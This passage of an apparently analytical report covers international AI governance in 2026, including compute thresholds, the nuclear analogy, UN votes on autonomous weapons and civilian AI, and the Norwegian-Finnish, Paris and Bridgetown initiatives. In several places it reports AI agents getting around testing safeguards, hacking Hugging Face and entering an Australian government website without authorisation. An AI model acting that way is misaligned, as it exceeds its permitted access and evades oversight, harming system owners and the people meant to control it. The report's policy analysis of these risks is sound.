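| 10²⁴ (MIRI) | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ (PauseAI) | 3 days | 9½ months |
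| 10²⁶ (lower end of the compact's range) | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ (upper end of the compact's range) | 9½ months | 79 years |

These times use the same speed and utilisation as the example. A cluster that might escape detection could complete a run prohibited under MIRI's limit in a month, but would need years to complete one prohibited under the compact's limit. A stricter limit is therefore much harder to enforce, which is why MIRI's draft needs such intrusive searches for chips.

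The inspector would know even less about what the model can do. Compute can help determine which models to examine, but it is a poor substitute for examining them. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that MIRI's researchers cite, a developer could match this model two years later with a ninth of the compute, about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be below the compact's threshold. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it to about a seventh. Conversely, a large training run may produce a harmless model for a single scientific task. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a limit on capability, but that nobody can reliably predict capability before training.

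### How far the nuclear analogy holds

AI chips are at least as easy to count as nuclear material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan is not a UN member and could not sign PauseAI's treaty, but it already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, so an international AI agency would have to act before or during training.

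Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it seems. Governments built the first nuclear programmes, whereas companies own most large AI data centres and guard their methods. But the United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. AI companies could probably accept inspectors who count chips, but they would resist the MIRI draft's requirement to show their training code to officials from a rival power.

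Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. This was possible because a power station is not a bomb, even though they share some technology. But a general AI model that helps design medicines may also help design a pathogen. MIRI's draft offers members supervised chips, existing models and narrow tools for fields such as medicine. A developing country that wants better general models would get none, and would have no seat on the Executive Council from which to object. It would be hard to persuade the G77, which has asked the UN for more access to AI, to accept these terms.

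The analogy is weakest on the interests of the leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. A superintelligence treaty would require the two leading AI powers to refrain from building the technology themselves. A US-Chinese protocol that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described in May 2026 is closer to the nuclear treaty, because it would restrict others more than the two countries themselves. He said the two governments would set it up to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

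MIRI's researchers take the nuclear regime as a model for controlling superintelligence, but they need a far more reliable regime, for a technology that is harder to contain. Experts generally credit the nuclear regime with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has lived with those four failures, but MIRI's researchers believe that one such failure with superintelligence would be enough to end humanity.

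There is still a case for starting small. States agreed the IAEA's statute in 1956, some 14 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. An AI agency could likewise begin by counting chips and sharing test methods, and gain stronger powers later if states wanted them. MIRI's researchers accept a gradual approach and describe stages that begin with transparency. They also warn that more chips spread around the world with each year of delay, which makes the later stages harder.

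### Rules set by importing countries

The compact argues that rules for AI developers depend on the cooperation of a few states, which may refuse. Countries that import AI can instead set their own conditions for any system sold in their markets, an approach the compact calls "demand-side governance".

If Brazil required every AI system in its banks and hospitals to pass a recognised safety test, an American developer would have to take the test or lose those customers, whether or not the US government approved. If South Korea, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates accepted the same certificate, it would be cheaper for the developer to test once than to leave all four markets. According to ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the launch, governments could also use public contracts and insurance rules, and countries with important minerals could bargain with those.

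The compact has no central regulator. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses, including AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or could cause irreversible loss of control;
- a common protocol for identifying extreme risks;
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses;
- an international insurance facility that would require strict safety standards before covering high-risk systems;
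- a "two-key" rule, under which an independent body as well as the developer must approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, Thomas Greminger (2026), who directs a security policy centre in Geneva, told the audience that AI "poses existential risks for the future of humanity", but his request was modest. He recommended the compact as "a rather light form of regulation". Its backers included the heads of the Red Cross federation and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, who are better known to most diplomats than the leaders of AI safety organisations. No major power has endorsed the compact.

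GCSP claims that the big powers already agree on more than people think, including on testing models before release. It cites laws in Brazil and South Korea, but also an American bill still in draft, voluntary standards, and the internal rules of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. These examples show that experts in many countries have similar worries, but not that governments would accept a common obligation. Trump's executive order of June 2026, which GCSP also counts as evidence of agreement, created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

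The compact's main advantage is that importing countries could begin without the United States or China. They would have to act together, though, because a developer can do without one small market, and the country may suffer more from losing the product than the developer does from losing the market. Open models are another problem. A bank can download one without any seller for the government to regulate, although the government could still regulate the bank.

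Import rules are best suited to harm from products in use, such as a faulty system in a hospital. They do much less about loss of control, which can happen before a company sells anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could refuse the product. The two-key rule would also come too late, because it applies at release. Insurers could price the damage from a cyberattack and charge careless developers more, but they could not pay out after an extinction.

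## General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons and on AI for development

States have voted at the UN every year since 2023 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2026 they also voted on the UN's role in civilian AI. No proposal for a superintelligence treaty has come to a vote there. The UN publishes each delegation's choice in a recorded vote, so these votes show what majorities want more clearly than speeches or consensus texts do. In 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on new rules for autonomous weapons and five voted against. A Russian draft on civilian AI, which stressed access for developing countries, passed by 79 to 57.

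### The campaign on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute's longest campaign at the UN concerns autonomous weapons. The institute published an open letter by AI researchers in 2015 and released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students, in 2017. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva. The institute's later methods, such as the conferences and the diplomat's guide of 2024, were closer to ordinary diplomacy. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and The Elders (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Ministers and UN officials at the forum called for treaty negotiations to begin that November.

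The institute joined a campaign that others had started. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that is older than the institute and has more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In October 2023, Secretary-General Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. According to Computer Weekly, they argued that "clear international red lines" would benefit all states, two years before the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The New York forum is good evidence that the institute had access, because six governments would be unlikely to share a platform with a group they considered marginal. But much more powerful people had made the forum's main demand three years earlier.

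The campaign came to rely mainly on a humanitarian argument. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known trajectory, and that people must keep control over the use of force. Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", and Stop Killer Robots repeated the line to the Assembly's disarmament committee a month later. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, similarly said in November 2026 that these weapons were killing innocent civilians and spreading to "bad actors". His statement does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

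"Control" has a different meaning in this campaign than in warnings about frontier AI. A drone that kills exactly the people its software was designed to identify is under its makers' control in the engineering sense, but the ICRC would still object because no person decided on those deaths. A government can therefore support a treaty on autonomous weapons without thinking that AI might escape human direction.

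Support for action has been overwhelming from the start. In the table, the figures are votes for, votes against and, where known, abstentions.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements of a future agreement | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
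| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5 | Normally in December |

All 193 member states sit on the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on drafts before the plenary does. Vote totals in the committee and the plenary differ partly because small missions miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* names five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes raised the total in favour from 161 in the committee to 166 in the 2024 plenary.

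The 163–5 vote almost certainly took place in the First Committee, although press reports attributed it to the General Assembly as a whole. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) dates the vote to October, but the plenary voted on 2 December in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch, and on 1 December in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The majority in favour held as the resolutions demanded more. The 2023 resolution did not call for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported that by 2025 states were asking the forum in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In 2026 they asked for negotiations. Resolutions often lose supporters when they move from expressing concern to seeking obligations, so the sustained majority is better evidence of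 what states want than any single vote total.

The opposition changed more than the majority did. Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the first opponents, with China, Israel and North Korea among those abstaining. The United States was on neither list. In 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States and Russia both want to avoid committing to limits on these weapons.

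The 2025 text lists an arms race, humanitarian crises, miscalculation and the spread of weapons to armed groups among the risks. That year the First Committee also considered a draft on the possible risks of building AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. A fault in such a system could kill far more people than any drone, even if the AI were no more capable than people.

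### Geneva, November 2026

The talks on a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and bans or restricts particular arms. Its members decide by consensus. In November 2023 they gave themselves up to 20 days of meetings over two years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards treaty talks. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

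The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, and the final session ran past 4 a.m.

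States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate". The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states could regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal that year.

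When decisions require consensus, a determined objector can weaken an agreement as well as block it. Suppose that 100 countries want to negotiate a treaty and one will agree only to discuss the subject. The 100 cannot outvote the one, and if they hold out, the talks may end without any mandate. The objector never wanted a treaty, so only the 100 would lose by that, which gives them a reason to accept weaker wording. The objector can wait for them to do so. Arguments about the agenda also help the objector, because they use up time before the deadline. A few military powers prevailed this way in Geneva a month after losing a vote by 163 to five in New York.

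The consensus rule was meant to keep the states that build these weapons in the talks, because a weapons treaty is worth less if they don't join. After more than a decade, the military powers are still taking part, but the talks have not produced a treaty.

Tegmark blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement". He urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the General Assembly, which could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. Another precedent is the ban on cluster bombs, which a group of governments led by Norway negotiated outside the UN after members of the same Geneva convention could not agree. States adopted that ban in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China.

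A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still do some good, because many countries make or buy armed drones, and those that joined would have to stop trading in the prohibited kinds. This approach is much less promising for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies whose models the safety organisations worry about.

### Three resolutions on civilian AI

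States have kept military AI out of the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI, which deal mainly with development. The United States proposed the first of them, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The risks it describes are that badly designed or malicious systems could widen inequality, reinforce bias or damage the integrity of information. States also agreed not to use AI that cannot comply with human-rights law. The resolution mentions human oversight, but its example is the review of automated decisions, such as a person checking why software refused someone a benefit, which would not help much against an agent that escapes its developer's control.

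China proposed the second resolution, on capacity-building, and the Assembly adopted it in July 2024, again without a vote. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reports 140 supporters. The resolution calls on the international community to help developing countries gain access to AI, following principles that include equality and mutual benefit. The main danger it describes is that poor countries will be left behind. China had co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one. Neither resolution required much of either country, and the Biden administration was still willing to work on AI at the UN.

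Russia drafted the third text, which divided member states. Its title refers only to supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly had created by consensus the year before. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, its 13 points would have states affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, widen developing countries' access to the technology and oppose its monopolisation by a handful of companies and states. The accounts of this text, like those of the other two resolutions, mention no provision on loss of control or catastrophic risk.

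The draft also says that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, a phrase that *Kommersant* quotes in Russian. The wording comes almost unchanged from the 2024 American resolution. UN drafters often reuse agreed language because governments find it awkward to oppose a sentence they have already accepted.

The Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and also includes every member state, approved the draft on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report based on an interview with a Russian diplomat, gives 42 abstentions. The UN's press release gives 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The UN's count is more reliable, because its staff record the votes and Russia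 had reason to make the result look less divided.

The diplomat, Dmitry Chumakov, said that most delegations did not believe the arguments of the countries trying to delay decisions. But only 79 of the 183 countries that voted or abstained, or 43 per cent, supported his own text. It passed because abstentions do not count towards the majority. The Russian news site Nakanune reported that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour.

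The opponents' reasons had little to do with AI's dangers:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
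- Britain said that the vote itself proved the lack of consensus.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. Chumakov said the procedural arguments were pretexts and the real dispute was over sharing technology and helping poorer countries. He may be partly right, as Western governments have resisted firm commitments on both in other UN talks. But the Europeans' record on the two new bodies supports their own explanation. In February 2026 America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China to appoint the Scientific Panel's members. Many of those allies then voted against a Russian text on supporting the panel.

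The US objection is more fundamental. During the February vote, US delegate Lauren Lovelace said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Shorouk*. A draft sponsored by Russia, Belarus and North Korea was likely to reinforce that concern.

An American vote against a development text is also not very informative by itself. The Second Committee approved 13 texts at the same meeting and held recorded votes on 12 of them. The United States opposed even the text on sand and dust storms, which passed 179 to three, because the text referred to meetings in Tehran.

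### The developing countries' case

Developing countries have explained their priorities most fully as a bloc. Iraq spoke for the G77 and China when the Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Iraqi delegate said AI could transform public services, education and health, but only under fair international rules that ensured equal access and prevented wider divides. He added that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its core priorities, "robust capacity-building and meaningful participation".

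The first of these is about resources, since a ministry without computing power can do little with a free model. Pledges at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 also covered computing power. Participation is about who writes the rules. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI as well as in governing it.

Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Global Dialogue, in 2027. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Both statements show that some developing countries wanted what the draft promised but doubted that it would deliver it, so the 79–57 split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

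The demand for a role reflects a fear that safety rules will lock in existing advantages. A limit on training compute, for example, could let companies that had already passed it keep selling their models while preventing newcomers from ever catching up. Licences raise a similar problem, because a large American company can afford the lawyers and tests more easily than a start-up in Nairobi. Russia appeals to this fear by complaining about monopolisation in its draft, although it has its own interest in Western technology.

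A lack of rules can entrench advantages too. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued in September 2026 that rejecting global governance of AI helped some major powers try to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Donald Trump had just told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there. Whether rules exist may therefore matter less to a country with little computing power than whether it has a vote on them and gets some of the technology.

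#### China's cooperation organisation

China offers such countries an alternative outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Chinese officials want it to help poorer countries build up their own AI and to coordinate rules and standards.

Its main attraction is that China has capable open models, engineers and money, and can offer training without waiting for 193 governments to agree. UN members, by contrast, dropped the fund proposed for the Global Digital Compact. A country that accepts China's help may come to depend on Chinese technology instead of American, but many governments would rather have two suppliers than one.

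The organisation's reach is still limited. Its Shanghai agreement had 29 signatories that July, so at least 50 of the 79 states that voted for the Russian draft had not signed it. A government risks nothing by voting for better access to AI, but it may annoy the United States by joining a Chinese-led body. The organisation is also in some tension with China's claim that the UN should play the central role in AI governance. China can say that the organisation and the UN complement each other, which is plausible for training courses but would be less so if the organisation began to set standards for its members that differed from the UN's.

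#### The safety organisations' reply

The AI safety organisations answer that countries without an AI industry also bear the risk. If a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, as ControlAI claims, then people in Zambia are at risk as much as people in California, even though Zambia would have no say in the decision to build it. The argument also applies to smaller dangers, since Australia had no part in building or testing the OpenAI agent that got into one of its government websites. The Simon Institute pointed out in 2023 that AI incidents in poorer countries often go unreported, so those governments may be more exposed than they know.

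The reply is a stronger argument for participation than for restraint. If every country bears the risk, every country has a claim to help decide how much of it is acceptable, which is close to what Iraq and Cuba asked for. But bearing a risk does not make a country willing to give up the benefits. A health minister who must choose between avoiding a small chance of catastrophe and having a diagnostic tool that would save lives this year may reasonably want the tool.

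How much the two aims conflict depends on the remedy. Incident reporting and pre-release testing would protect importing countries and take little from them. Most developing countries could also accept a ban on training the very largest models without losing anything they have now, though they would give up any cheaper and better models that would have followed. The much stricter limit in MIRI's draft treaty would be harder for the G77 to accept, because the treaty offers developing countries neither better general models nor a guaranteed say in the rules.

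## The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Bridgetown summit, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, many governments took up much of what AI safety organisations had been asking for, including tests before release, shared incident reports, verification and an international institution. They did so in three appeals: one from Norway and Finland in September, one from France in early November, and one from the UN and Barbados two weeks later. None of them binds any state. The United States and China, meanwhile, agreed on a dialogue of their own.

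### The call of 21 September

The idea for the first appeal came up at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, northern Finland, where the Arctic was on the agenda. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed there to lead it. They had about a week before world leaders met in New York for the General Assembly, and spent most of it on telephone diplomacy, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Støre also spoke to Guterres, who welcomed the plan, and travelled to Canada to discuss it with Prime Minister Mark Carney.

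Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the call at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. No government from Latin America or South Asia signed at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states, about one in six UN members, and the Commission had signed, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

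The leaders described the danger in mild terms. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and does not mention extinction or catastrophe. Guterres had been much blunter days earlier. He named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

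The text uses weaker language about severity than the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which referred to "catastrophic" harm, but it makes firmer claims about the evidence. The Bletchley Declaration described what frontier models might do, whereas in 2026 governments wrote that they had already seen AI systems get around testing safeguards and enter real-world systems without authorisation.

The leaders made three requests:

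1. They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

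The first request has a gap. A company can promise to test, but it can drop the promise when a competitor gets ahead. Only a government can make testing mandatory in any lasting sense, and the text includes no request for governments to pass a law requiring it.

The second request partly meets the developing countries' demand for help, and the leaders add that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. That may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

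The third request revived the idea of an international agency, which Guterres's advisory body had put off in 2024. The leaders included verification but left out enforcement, and the word "explore" commits them to very little. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA but would not say whether it should be part of the UN or a more regional arrangement.

The leaders did not ask for a slowdown either (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Stubb said the choice was between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and that he preferred cooperation. Støre came closer to the safety organisations' view, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps them under control (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

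### The absentees

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times reported. All four are permanent members of the Security Council, and together they host most of the leading AI developers. The text does not explain their absence, and none of the four seems to have given a public reason for it.

Some of the reasons are easy to guess. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An institution that sets standards and enables verification would be a form of global governance. France was already preparing its own initiative through the G7, which it chaired that year.

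China's absence is harder to explain, because Beijing says the UN should lead on AI. It may have objected to joining a text that American allies had drafted in a week, or to verification, but this is speculation.

Støre admitted that progress depended heavily on Washington and Beijing, and said there was deep unease about AI in both capitals. He placed some hope in the G7, since any agreement there would include the United States.

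### Who shaped the call

The clearest evidence of influence concerns the AI companies. On 16 September, five days before the launch, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response because he found it thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. He added that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). He gave the newspaper VG the same explanation after the launch, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

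An official credited the warnings of the executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, which is the strongest of the three grades of evidence. This shows that the warnings prompted the call, but not that the companies asked for it or drafted any of it. The executives had called for slower development, but the leaders left that out of their call.

There is much less evidence that the safety organisations played a part. No published account mentions any of them being at the dinner in Rovaniemi or on the telephone calls that followed. Some of the signatories had sent people to the red-lines campaign's workshops, but attendance is the weakest grade of evidence.

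The wording overlaps a little more. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* gives the three parts of the agreement the campaign wanted: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee the result. The leaders' third request includes milder versions of verification and the independent body but omits the prohibitions, which were the point of the campaign. Verification and a new body also appear in so many proposals, including some from Guterres, that the match is weak evidence of where the leaders found them. The rarest element is convening states when AI crosses a capability threshold, but ministers had already discussed thresholds in Seoul in 2024.

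No official has credited a safety organisation. In Norway, the think tank Langsikt was prominent in a heated press debate about AI risk in the spring of 2026. The Digi.no opinion piece *Hvem får lov til å frykte KI?* complained that one newspaper had cast Langsikt's staff as paid doomsayers. Nothing connects Langsikt to Støre's initiative. His government's interest in the subject also predates the summer's incidents. In March, Norway and Canada agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a "foundational design principle", according to the Norwegian Government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026).

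So nothing shows that a safety organisation shaped the call. The movement's ideas may still have reached Støre indirectly, through people at the companies who share them. The NTB report of his remarks also quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But Støre himself mentioned only the three chief executives.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection

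The Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, which had criticised the Bletchley Park summit for its focus on frontier risks, found this call too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could meanwhile carry on undisturbed.

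Spielkamp wanted the European Union and the United States to use their existing laws. They could enforce European rules on technology, apply the laws against computer hacking and make developers liable for damage. He said the irresponsible conduct would soon end if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

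No signatory appears to have answered him directly. The closest reply came from Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, when a radio presenter asked what an appeal would change. He conceded the question was fair, but said governments had little choice except diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries controlled the frontier of research.

Both sides are partly right. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission, and a prosecutor can investigate that without a new treaty. But most of the companies are American, so Norway could do little without the US government's help. Hacking laws also usually require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to attack. And punishment comes after the harm, which people who fear loss of control want to prevent. A government could sign the call and still follow Spielkamp's advice.

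### The Paris Call for AI Security

Emmanuel Macron's initiative brought AI companies in as signatories. On 9 November he gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video link to follow up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The participants included the leaders of eight other countries, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Yoshua Bengio. Executives of seven companies, including Altman and Amodei, also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). No official represented the European Union.

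The Paris Call is more specific than the Norwegian-Finnish one. Its signatories promised a common method for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warning of serious incidents and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

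Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, give qualified outside experts access, and plan ways to interrupt the models. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers to report dangers without fear of reprisal. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. That partly meets Spielkamp's complaint, although the signatories did not present it as an answer to him.

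Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reported. Only six states signed on the day, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not among them, and neither was the United States. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could oversee models in different ways.

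Later reports give larger numbers, mainly because the Paris Call stayed open for signature. By 20 November the UN counted 17 states and 10 AI developers. Three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. One more state and one more company may have joined over the weekend. But Macron was counting people, and a country can be represented by two, as Finland was in September, so the two totals could also describe the same list.

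### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, explained its origins to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said concern had risen because AI models had hacked into websites and taken actions that did not match the goals people had given them. In September, 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, compared with about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017.

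The UN's advance estimates of attendance ranged from about 150 to more than 250 people, in person and online. The UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, the heads of AI safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and some Chinese experts were also due to attend. The agenda excluded military uses, as the UN's other work on civilian AI does, though Guterres again called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

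Guterres referred in his opening speech to warnings of existential threats, which he attributed to the people who develop AI. He said the world had a responsibility to take these warnings seriously because of who was giving them, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. Like Støre, he cited the developers as his authority rather than the campaigners who had warned the UN for years.

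Much of the summit was about countries that have no frontier developers. Gill said that rich countries have about 500 computer-security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. He also told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from frontier models in American or Chinese laboratories. This considerably widens the meaning of "AI safety" to include problems unrelated to an agent escaping its developer, such as a hospital program that misreads Caribbean patients' records.

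#### Promises and proposals

The hosts ended the meeting with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which was the aim of the Norwegian-Finnish call.

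Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, so that neighbouring countries could share a basic supply of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would fund the pools jointly. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the pools are only a proposal so far and that the Call to Action includes no firm funding pledges. Guterres's fund for AI capacity-building has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, 30 times the sum that states dropped from the Global Digital Compact in 2024, but no donor has come forward publicly.

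Mottley made the summit's most concrete demand. An interviewer asked whether a frontier AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models. She said yes to both. According to UN News, she argued that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale".

This is the simplest form of the importing countries' approach to regulation, and Barbados could write it into its next contract. But a kill switch would protect Barbados only from a product it had bought, not from an agent that broke into a Barbadian bank from a server in another country. For that, Barbados would need liability rules that a foreign court would enforce.

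### A framework instead of a treaty

Guterres's main request was for states to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Gill had said of the framework beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own systems for AI safety.

Governments negotiate a treaty word by word, sign it and usually put it before their parliaments. A state that has joined and then breaks the rules violates international law, and other states can hold it to account. A framework of the kind Gill described contains shared terms, methods and standards that each government can copy into its own laws, adapt or ignore. No state can be in breach of it. (The name can mislead, because the UN's Framework Convention on Climate Change is a treaty.)

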